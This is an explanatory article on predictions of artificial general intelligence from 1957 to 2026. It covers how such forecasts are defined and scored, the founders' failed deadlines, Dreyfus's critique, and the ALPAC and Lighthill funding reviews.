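# Predictions that artificial general intelligence was near, 1957 to 2026, and what their failures did to opinion

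## What an AGI forecast claims and how it can miss

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do most or all intellectual work at human level across domains, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. Researchers have predicted dates for its arrival since the field began in the 1950s, and company heads and professional forecasters later did the same. AGI had not arrived by most of the dates that have now passed. In the 2020s, however, AI improved faster than many forecasters expected.

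A forecast that anyone can check later states a target, a date and a degree of confidence. "AGI by 2030" gives a date but leaves the target vague and omits the confidence. Two people who both say it may expect different events, and one may be nearly certain while the other is guessing.

### The target

The idea of artificial general intelligence is older than the phrase, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can take the place of a human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind and is a co-author of the 2026 paper, coined the phrase independently in 2001.

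Definitions have multiplied since. The charter of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves room to argue over "most". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a commercial definition. According to press reports of December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI only with systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Other definitions draw on psychologists' tests of human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. It scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory storage among the worst gaps. Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, but they would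 compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and report a profile of its strengths and weaknesses. They think a system below the sample's median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work.

The best-known series of surveys, by the research organisation AI Impacts, uses two fixed definitions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put both to AI researchers in late 2023. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. Under both definitions, respondents had to ignore cases where being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and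 to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The researchers' combined forecast reached 50% for HLMI in 2047 but for full automation of labour only in 2116. The two targets look almost the same, since an occupation consists of tasks and machines that do every task better should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. They suggest that thinking through particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) before answering may have made respondents more cautious, or that some took the question about occupations to require adoption despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, also treats the later date as requiring economic deployment, although the wording of the question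 rules out that reading.

Even the label HLMI has no single meaning. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of researchers that had already used the 2023 definition. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which, for one group of respondents, HLMI stood for "human-level machine intelligence" and meant machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This target is easier because the machines can fall short on nearly a tenth of the tasks and need not be cheaper than human workers.

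Forecasters can also predict a substitute for AGI that is easier to measure, such as a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about both AGI and the time horizon measured by METR, an evaluation organisation. The time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Forecasts of it can be checked within months, but a long time horizon may not amount to general intelligence.

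### The date and the confidence

Suppose three people forecast AGI in 2025. They agree on a definition and a judge, and "by 2030" means by the end of that year. Anna says "AGI by 2030", Ben says "a 50% chance by 2030" and Clara says "a 10% chance by 2030". On 1 January 2031, the judge rules that AGI has not arrived.

Anna was plainly wrong in a way that Ben and Clara were not, because each of them allowed for this outcome. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, measures this difference. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Anna stated her forecast without a probability, so the table lists it as 100%.

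| Forecast | Score if AGI has not arrived | Score if AGI has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: "AGI by 2030" | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ben: 50% by 2030 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Clara: 10% by 2030 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The rule rewards honest forecasts. If the real chance of the event is *q* and a forecaster states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating in either direction makes the score worse on average, though it may not on a single question. Clara's excellent result in 2031 does not show that 10% was the right number, and a forecast of 1% would have scored better still.

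Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. Judging this takes a long series of forecasts, not a single question. A weather service can check its calibration every week. Skill also requires more than calibration. A service that announced the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be well calibrated but would not help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

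AGI will arrive once or not at all, so there is no series of outcomes to check forecasts against. As Sarma and colleagues point out, nobody can yet have a record of forecasting it correctly. If a thousand people each say "50% by 2030", one event will settle all their forecasts, so they provide only one test. Forecasters build records on precise, short-term questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, but a good record on those may not carry over to a vague event decades away.

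A median date is the year by which a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance. The other half of the probability falls on later years, and perhaps some of it on "never", but newspapers often report the median as a prediction that AGI will come in that year. The survey that gave 2047 as the median for HLMI also gave a 10% chance by 2027. If HLMI has not arrived by the start of 2028, that will not show the 10% forecast was wrong, because it implied a 90% chance of that outcome.

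Stated confidence also depends on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. Respondents asked for a year put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for a probability put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate, so they averaged the results with equal weight. They also asked respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so a delay caused by a war that halted research would not show the forecast was wrong.

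### Four ways to miss

The plainest way for a forecast to fail is to get the date wrong. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1980 they could not. Because he set a broad target and a definite deadline, later arguments about definitions can't make the prediction correct.

A forecaster can also correctly predict a milestone but be wrong to treat it as a sign of general intelligence. People long took chess as a sign of intelligence because humans who play it well tend to be good at other difficult things. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could do almost nothing else. Someone who had forecast a computer champion by 2000 would have been right about that, but wrong to expect general intelligence to come with it. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than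 We Think*, calls the assumption that every advance on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence the first-step fallacy, a term that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards the moon.

Mitchell extends the point to benchmarks. By 2021 programs had outscored the human comparison group on tests with "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" in their names, sometimes by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. Her assessment of those programs is now dated, but it is still unsafe to infer from a test's name what a high score means. Forecasters can fairly complain that people tend to stop counting a skill as intelligence once a machine has it, and that no forecast can be judged correct if the target keeps moving. The remedy is to write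 down beforehand what will count and hold both forecasters and critics to it.

Sometimes a capability arrives without the expected change in the economy. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in common products and from measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software may spread faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up is much easier than reorganising a hospital or a factory, so the figure is weak evidence about how quickly AGI would change either. A definition can also make AGI depend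 on commercial success. Under the reported $100 billion test, a system could match human workers at every task and still fall short because it had too few customers.

The last kind of miss is to forecast AGI too late. If AGI had arrived in 2029, Clara's 10% would have received a penalty of 0.81, far larger than the penalty for Ben's 50%. People notice this error less than Anna's, because a forecast that is too early visibly fails when its date passes, while "not before 2060" can go unexamined until AGI arrives. Forecasting too late may also do more harm. Sarma and colleagues note that if the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years are right, governments would have to do much of their preparation in far less time, or it would come too late.

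### Missed dates and the possibility of AGI

A missed date does not show that the whole idea was mistaken, though critics sometimes conclude that it does. The document that launched the field, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, makes one claim about what is possible and another about how soon progress could come. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people can "in principle" describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They also thought that a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on one or more of the problems in a single summer.

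The results of summer 1956 could refute the second claim but not the first, which sets no date. The absence of AGI by 1980 is compatible with its arrival in 1981, in 2081 or never. Showing that AGI is impossible would require an argument about machines or minds that doesn't depend on missed deadlines. Believers also cannot treat the conjecture's survival through so many missed deadlines as evidence for it, since no deadline could have refuted it.

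Missed dates count against the methods that produced them and the belief that the problem was easy. Mitchell draws this narrower conclusion. She blames the overconfidence on a poor understanding of intelligence, and hopes that a better one will help people build machines that are actually intelligent. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", conceded about as much when he said at the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop that "AI was harder than we thought."

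### Chronology, 1956 to 2026

Funding for AI has risen and fallen with expectations. An AI winter is a period in which AI's funding and reputation fall after disappointed expectations. An early use of the term appears in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the printed version of a 1984 conference panel. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case for the next five years in which government programmes collapse, every start-up fails, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He did not think this likely, "nor even a milder version of it". A winter set in about five years later, and Mitchell recalls being advised, when she finished her doctorate in 1990, to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

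- **1956.** The Dartmouth workshop founded the field.
- **1957 to 1973.** Leading researchers predicted human-level machines within a generation. Sceptical official reports followed in the United States (1966, on machine translation) and in Britain (1973), and both governments cut funding. This was the first winter.
- **Early 1980s.** Companies invested in expert systems, programs that apply human specialists' rules to one narrow field. Japan began its Fifth Generation computer project, and the United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative.
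- **Late 1980s.** Expert systems failed in situations that their rules did not cover, and the second winter began.
- **1990s and 2000s.** Machine learning, which builds predictive models from data, advanced on specific tasks, and many of its practitioners kept their distance from the name AI. Deep Blue won its match in 1997.
- **From about 2010.** Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, revived hopes of general intelligence. AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016, and OpenAI published its charter in 2018.
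- **2022 and 2023.** OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4. Between the surveys of those two years the researchers' median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier.
- **2025 and 2026.** Heads of leading AI companies gave dates only a few years off, while researchers still had no agreed test for whether a new model counts as AGI. OpenAI itself issued new principles in 2026 with less emphasis on AGI than its charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

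## The founders' forecasts, 1957 to 1973

### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

The best-known early forecasts come from a speech Herbert Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. He spoke for his colleague Allen Newell as well as himself, and the text appeared as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Operations research uses mathematics to improve decisions such as factory schedules. Simon and Newell wanted to extend it to "ill-structured" problems, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, in which the goal is vague or nobody has a practical method of calculation. They argued that computers could now tackle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to a good answer but do not guarantee one.

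Simon admitted that successful programs of this kind were still very few. He described several in a passage that appears in Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), a blog post about the talk. One program learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, which he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. Others designed small electric motors, played a fair game of checkers or composed music using Palestrina's counterpoint. On the strength of these results and the pace of research, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years:

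- A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

He added that machines would, in a "visible future", handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this claim about general intelligence. The ten-year deadline applied only to the four narrower predictions.

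A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, thirty years past the deadline. The predicted theorem also missed the deadline, though some people thought for a while that it was close. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for proving that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal in a way he believed the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, traced the proof back to Pappus, who wrote in about AD 300. The music prediction is hard to score because Simon did not say which critics would judge. He reported that a competent judge already found the computer's music interesting in 1957. The psychology prediction was clearer, and it failed because most theories in 1967 took other forms.

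The mathematician Richard Bellman soon wrote to the journal to object. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarized him as calling their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

### Simon in 1960, Minsky in 1961 and 1967

Simon's other famous forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, usually appears without its context. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their original texts. He concluded that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known ones, including Simon's twenty-year forecast.

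In the original, Simon was discussing which jobs people would still hold in 1980. He thought comparative advantage would decide this, with machines taking the tasks where their productivity most exceeded people's. People would keep jobs in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and some problem solving that follows no set procedure and some face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was talking about anything like HLMI.

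The passage softens the forecast less than this suggests. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or tend four gardens in a day, while a person can process ten invoices or tend two gardens. The machine is better at both jobs, but each garden it tends leaves 25 invoices unprocessed, compared with five for a person. If machines are scarce, more gets done when people tend the gardens. Comparative advantage explains who would do a job, and it can leave work for people even when machines are able to do all of it. Simon made this distinction himself, putting the twenty-year claim under "technologically" and the surviving jobs under "economically". HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people at everything, and the omitted lines show that Simon did not expect that, or mass unemployment. His claim about what machines would be able to do by 1980 still failed.

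Marvin Minsky, who later ran the AI laboratory at MIT with Seymour Papert, was more guarded at first. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. They had not done so when he died in 2016, though he had said only that they might. But by 1967 he wrote that he was convinced people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that deadline passed between 1992 and 1997.

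### The *Life* magazine quotation

Minsky denied making the most extravagant forecast attributed to him. In November 1970 *Life* published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself and reach genius level within months.

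Muehlhauser assembled the evidence against the quotation. Two histories of the field, by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that Minsky denied it vehemently and wrote a rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at Stanford, told McCorduck that the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because it was changing computers. Raphael also said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although according to Crevier it could barely negotiate a straight corridor.

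The *Life* reporter, though unreliable, may have quoted Minsky correctly, and Minsky's own later account is not much better supported. He recalled sharing John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take four to 400 years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. McCarthy gave a reporter a similar range, five to 500 years, in 1977. Because the evidence is so uncertain, the *Life* quotation should not count as a failed forecast. Minsky's 1967 statement, which he published himself, is optimistic enough to use instead.

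### Good's moving date

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, wrote about the question four times in eleven years. His forecasts covered both AGI and what would follow it. He argued that once people had built a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one, and technical progress would explode. By 1965 he was writing about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity.

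| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (about 1972 to 1989), if it came within a century at all |
| 1962 | A machine with a baby's latent intelligence or better, which people educate until it can design its successor | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not within the twentieth century |
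| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus 10 years |

Good's central date moved fifteen years later, from 1979 to 1994, in the eleven years between his first forecast and his last. Some of that shift may reflect his change of target from a useful artificial brain to an ultraintelligent machine, which is harder to build. He stated his uncertainty far better than Simon did, giving ranges and, in 1965, a rough probability. His ranges were still too narrow, and the last one ended in 2004.

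### Why informed people believed it

Chess was one reason for the founders' forecasts. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, submitted in 1949, Shannon hoped that a good solution to the chess problem would "act as a wedge" for more significant problems, including translation. In a history that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recall that the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s went further, thinking that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human thought. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also give the obvious objection, which few seem to have raised then, that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

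The early results were also good, and they came quickly. Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former champion of Connecticut. The Logic Theorist, which Simon had described in Pittsburgh, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Two years later its successor, the General Problem Solver, could solve the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played legal chess on a six-by-six board, and a year later another did so on a full board. Anyone who extrapolated from these results would have expected a great deal by 1967.

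In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet McCarthy £500 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and Levy won. Papert, Donald Michie and Ed Kozdrowicki had joined McCarthy's side, raising the stake to £1,250, according to Filman (1983).

Extrapolating from early progress to the final goal is the first-step fallacy, which Bar-Hillel had seen in machine translation. Researchers there solved many problems in the first year or so, and many of them thought a working system was close. Counting solved problems made the job look nearly finished, but they had solved the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard. In 1965 Dreyfus found the same reasoning in a leading anthology, *Computers and Thought*, whose editors defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal".

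### How a method that works on small problems fails on large ones

Many early programs searched for a solution by trying possible steps, then the possible steps after those, until they reached one or ran out of time. The number of sequences multiplies with every step, which computer scientists call combinatorial explosion. In noughts and crosses there are at most 362,880 ways to fill the nine squares in order, so a computer can try them all. A chess player has roughly 30 legal moves each turn. The table is based on a computer that examines a million sequences a second, which is generous for the period.

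| Turns ahead | Sequences to examine | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | under a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 810,000 | under a second |
| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 656 billion | about 8 days |
| 10 | 590 trillion | about 19 years |

Looking ahead to the end of a chess game is hopeless. Claude Shannon calculated that if each pair of moves, one by White and one by Black, offers about a thousand possibilities and a game lasts 40 pairs, there are 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible games. According to Dr. Dobb's, that is more than the number of atoms in the known universe.

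With this method, a computer a thousand times as fast can search only two turns further ahead in the same time. Muehlhauser mentions that a 2015 smartphone, the Samsung Galaxy S6, is 2.9 million times as fast at arithmetic as the IBM 704, which ran one of the chess programs of 1957. That increase in speed would extend the search by a little over four turns.

Heuristics were supposed to solve the problem by discarding unpromising moves. A program that keeps the three best-looking moves out of 30 at each turn can easily search ten turns ahead, because there are only 59,049 sequences. But it can't find a winning line if it discards any of the moves in it. If it keeps the right move 95% of the time, the chance that it does so ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Over twenty turns, the chance falls to 36%. Dreyfus said that the heuristics of 1965 either excluded some good moves or left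 the search open to exponential growth.

This obstacle is serious, but far faster machines and better programs overcame it in chess, decades after the forecast. It is greater in ordinary life, where nobody can even list the possible actions.

### Dreyfus's critique and the replies

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher whose brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Hubert Dreyfus through this connection to evaluate the AI work that Newell and Simon led there. His report appeared in December 1965.

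He began by reviewing the field's record. Game playing, problem solving and translation had shown early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulty, while pattern recognition had been hard from the start. The chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Someone working in the field had predicted in 1957 that a device would read a whole printed page at a glance within about two years. In 1959 the best estimates known to Bar-Hillel, a translation specialist, put a reliable print reader five years away. In 1963 Anthony Oettinger, another translation specialist, saw no versatile print reader coming in the foreseeable future.

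Dreyfus then argued that people avoid combinatorial explosion by means the programs lacked. Simon had recorded the words of a chess player who "noticed" that a rook was undefended and only then began to calculate. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a human player considers well under 100 positions before a move, so this player could hardly have found the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus thought cues from the whole board had guided the player's attention, even though he had not examined them one by one.

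People also see what is essential in a problem. Simon's group had sorted twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before running a program, to help it plan proofs in logic. Dreyfus thought the programmers had supplied the insight and left the routine part to the machine.

His third point concerned ambiguity, which he illustrated with an example from Bar-Hillel. A child is looking for his toy box, and "the box was in the pen". Any reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A program would need that fact and countless others like it, and a way to find the relevant one without searching them all.

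Dreyfus derived his own forecasts from this. He expected progress in rote association and in simple formal tasks such as checkers and elementary logic, but little in complex formal games such as chess. He expected none from digital computers in everyday activities such as understanding language, and recommended that people and computers work together instead. He compared researchers who pressed on to alchemists, who extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

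Newell and Simon criticised Dreyfus's report vigorously, according to Brey. Papert drafted a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, and in its preface accused Dreyfus of reviving an old game of "generating curious arguments". Dreyfus had accused Simon's group of keeping silent while its chess program lost, and in a chapter headed "Liars?" Papert took up questions such as whether Simon had hidden the difficulties. Muehlhauser, who read the report half a century later and had expected to side with its critics, found that the AI community had hardly responded to it. He writes that researchers who did respond often misrepresented arguments that anyone could check in the original. He judged Dreyfus's critique of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

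That verdict is fair to Dreyfus's critique of the methods, but it does not cover everything he wrote. He often said that a "digital computer" could not do something when, as Muehlhauser notes, he meant one programmed with the techniques of the day. Read literally, the claim has failed, because digital computers now translate well and hold conversations. They do it with neural networks, which spread each function over many simple components. Dreyfus had quoted Shannon's suggestion that language and pattern recognition might need a machine organised in that way. He took this to rule out digital computers, but engineers later ran such networks on them.

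In 1965 Dreyfus said where programs would succeed as well as where they would fail, and gave reasons for the difference. This made his forecast more informative than that of a critic who predicts failure every year and looks wise until the year the machine works. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, an online article about Dreyfus as a forecaster, overlooks this in objecting that he always predicted failure, so there is nothing to learn from his having been right once. Other sceptics of the time argued less well. The librarian Mortimer Taube, whose book came out in 1961, rested much of his case on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and Muehlhauser found him unpersuasive.

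### Were the optimists typical?

Several prominent people were more cautious than Simon. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider predicted a long partnership between people and computers. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

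At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, with the right program, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture of computing was almost completely false, but did not persuade him.

Shannon is harder to classify. At the same panel he said that attempts to simulate thought had so far met with qualified success, and in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Muehlhauser concludes that Shannon did not think HLMI plausible within a few decades. But Mitchell quotes him in 1961 as "confidently" expecting something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. A historian could present him as a sceptic or an enthusiast by choosing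 which remark to quote, and the same may be true of others who left fewer remarks.

The business press took the optimists seriously but did not adopt their dates. In the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) discussed the fear that computers would reduce most people to an inferior role, and thought research would probably enormously improve machines' ability to learn and create.

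Nobody surveyed AI researchers in the 1950s or 1960s, so their typical view is unknown. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early papers in the field gave no indication of how soon human-level machines might come. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, and a forecast of twenty years is easier to remember than one with no date. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy shared the optimism of Simon and Minsky in the early years, whatever McCarthy said later. The founders' forecasts were therefore sincere and came from the centre of the field, but they may not represent it. When Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50. By then, a year before the Lighthill report, many researchers had begun to realise how hard the problem was.

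## Government funders and the promises of AI, 1966 to 1993

American and British government agencies paid for much of the early research on AI. In the 1960s and early 1970s, some of them asked outsiders whether the research was delivering what researchers had promised, and several branches of the field lost their funding as a result. By the early 1980s governments were spending heavily on AI again, this time mostly in response to narrower promises.

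### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM had a computer translate a small set of Russian sentences into English, among them "TNT is produced from coal." Hutchins (2004) quotes a newspaper report in which Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation might be an accomplished fact in important fields of several languages. The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation paid for about a decade of work on machine translation, mainly because they hoped to read Russian documents more cheaply.

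In 1963 the three agencies asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had challenged Minsky's optimism in 1961. Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC* that two other members, Anthony Oettinger and David Hays, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

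In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC accepted two reasons for funding research on automatic language processing. The work could be good science in a field relevant to the agency, or it could clearly promise to save money or meet a practical need soon. The committee decided that the agencies had paid mainly for practical results, and it judged the work by that standard.

The results were poor. After eight years the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. One system translated the Russian for guinea pigs, literally "little sea pigs", as "maritime piglets". Another printed several possible translations of a word and left the reader to choose. A 1965 study by the American Institutes for Research compared people reading the Air Force's machine translations with people reading human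 translations of the same documents.

| Machine translation | Loss of accuracy | Loss of speed | Loss of comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics, edited by a person | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, edited by a person | 5% | 11% | 23% |

Editing improved the Air Force's machine translations, but the edited versions cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $33 for outside contractors. A government service that used freelance translators charged $16 per thousand English words and guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. The average document took the Air Force's system 109 days, largely because of queues, editing and production.

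The committee also doubted that anyone needed the machines. The freelance service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The government spent about $13 million a year on all its translation, and its agencies had spent about $20 million in ten years on machine translation research. Even a perfect system that cost nothing to run would have taken a year and a half to repay that. Hutchins thinks the research cost closer to $12 million or $13 million, still about as much as a year of translation, because ALPAC's total included computer equipment, work in linguistics that had little to do with translation, and $59,000 for ALPAC itself.

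ALPAC concluded that useful machine translation of general scientific text did not exist and that "none is in immediate prospect". It thought sudden success very unlikely, but said nobody could rule it out. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible one day. He said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers could acquire the basic knowledge it required. Yngve thought a machine would have to understand a text to translate it adequately.

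The committee printed some of the 1954 sentences beside the output of four systems from 1964 and 1965, and observed that the older ones read better. Hutchins calls this comparison a major flaw. The 1954 program could translate only sentences its builders had prepared for, while the later systems had to translate unprepared scientific prose, and two of them were still experimental. He is right that the comparison does not show ten years of decline, but it does show why Dostert's forecast went wrong, because he had extrapolated from a demonstration that avoided nearly all the difficulties.

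ALPAC wanted some research on computers and language to continue. Pierce recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, which studies language using computers, at four or five centres. The Academy attached his statement to the report because it feared that officials who read only the report might stop funding that work too.

The agencies had begun to lose interest before ALPAC reported. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) described four or five years of growing pessimism and shrinking budgets. Georgetown had received nothing after 1963, according to Hutchins, and projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had also ended. ALPAC's own figures show a less steady decline. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, rose to more than $2 million in 1964, then fell to $680,000 in 1965.

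Some people still believed in the technology. R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project by then, told Nelson that freely usable machine translation would arrive within four or five years, perhaps sooner. He also admitted that exaggerated claims had soured many people on it. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly used unedited machine translations from Russian. They were satisfied with them, although "no one is raving about the grammatical beauty". The translations cost no less than human ones but arrived much sooner.

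Hutchins describes a gradual decline in American work on machine translation after ALPAC, with Wayne State University continuing until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Histories of AI often say that ALPAC stopped the work outright, and the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, quoted by Muehlhauser, says the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Hutchins agrees that substantial American funding disappeared for some twenty years. The damage to opinion was as serious, because the public and other scientists came to think machine translation was hopeless, and for years researchers kept quiet about their interest in it. ALPAC had said only that useful machine translation was not close and that the agencies didn't need it. The committee was right about the timing and Macdonald was wrong, but many people concluded that machine translation was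 impossible. Hutchins also faults the committee for considering only the American government's need to translate Russian, when businesses in a growing world economy needed many other languages.

### The Lighthill report and its critics

Britain's main funder of university science, the Science Research Council, had a different problem. It was receiving more applications for AI research, and the Edinburgh group was pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. The council's chairman wanted an outsider's opinion and chose Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids. Lighthill spent two months reading and corresponding, finished in July 1972, and called the result a "highly personal view". The council published it the next year, with comments by other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

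Lighthill divided the field into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, meaning programs for practical jobs such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, building robots, was a "bridge" between them. By robots he meant any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, including programs that played chess or talked about toy blocks on a table. He thought automation and brain research had clear aims and some respectable achievements, but that work in category B was failing and that AI was therefore not really one subject.

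Lighthill reported that most people in the field admitted to disappointment after twenty-five years. A mathematician himself, he singled out one cause, the combinatorial explosion. Programs succeeded only when their designers supplied a lot of human knowledge about a particular subject, which was a setback for anyone who hoped that general methods would produce general intelligence. DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, worked relatively well because its designers had put so much chemistry into it.

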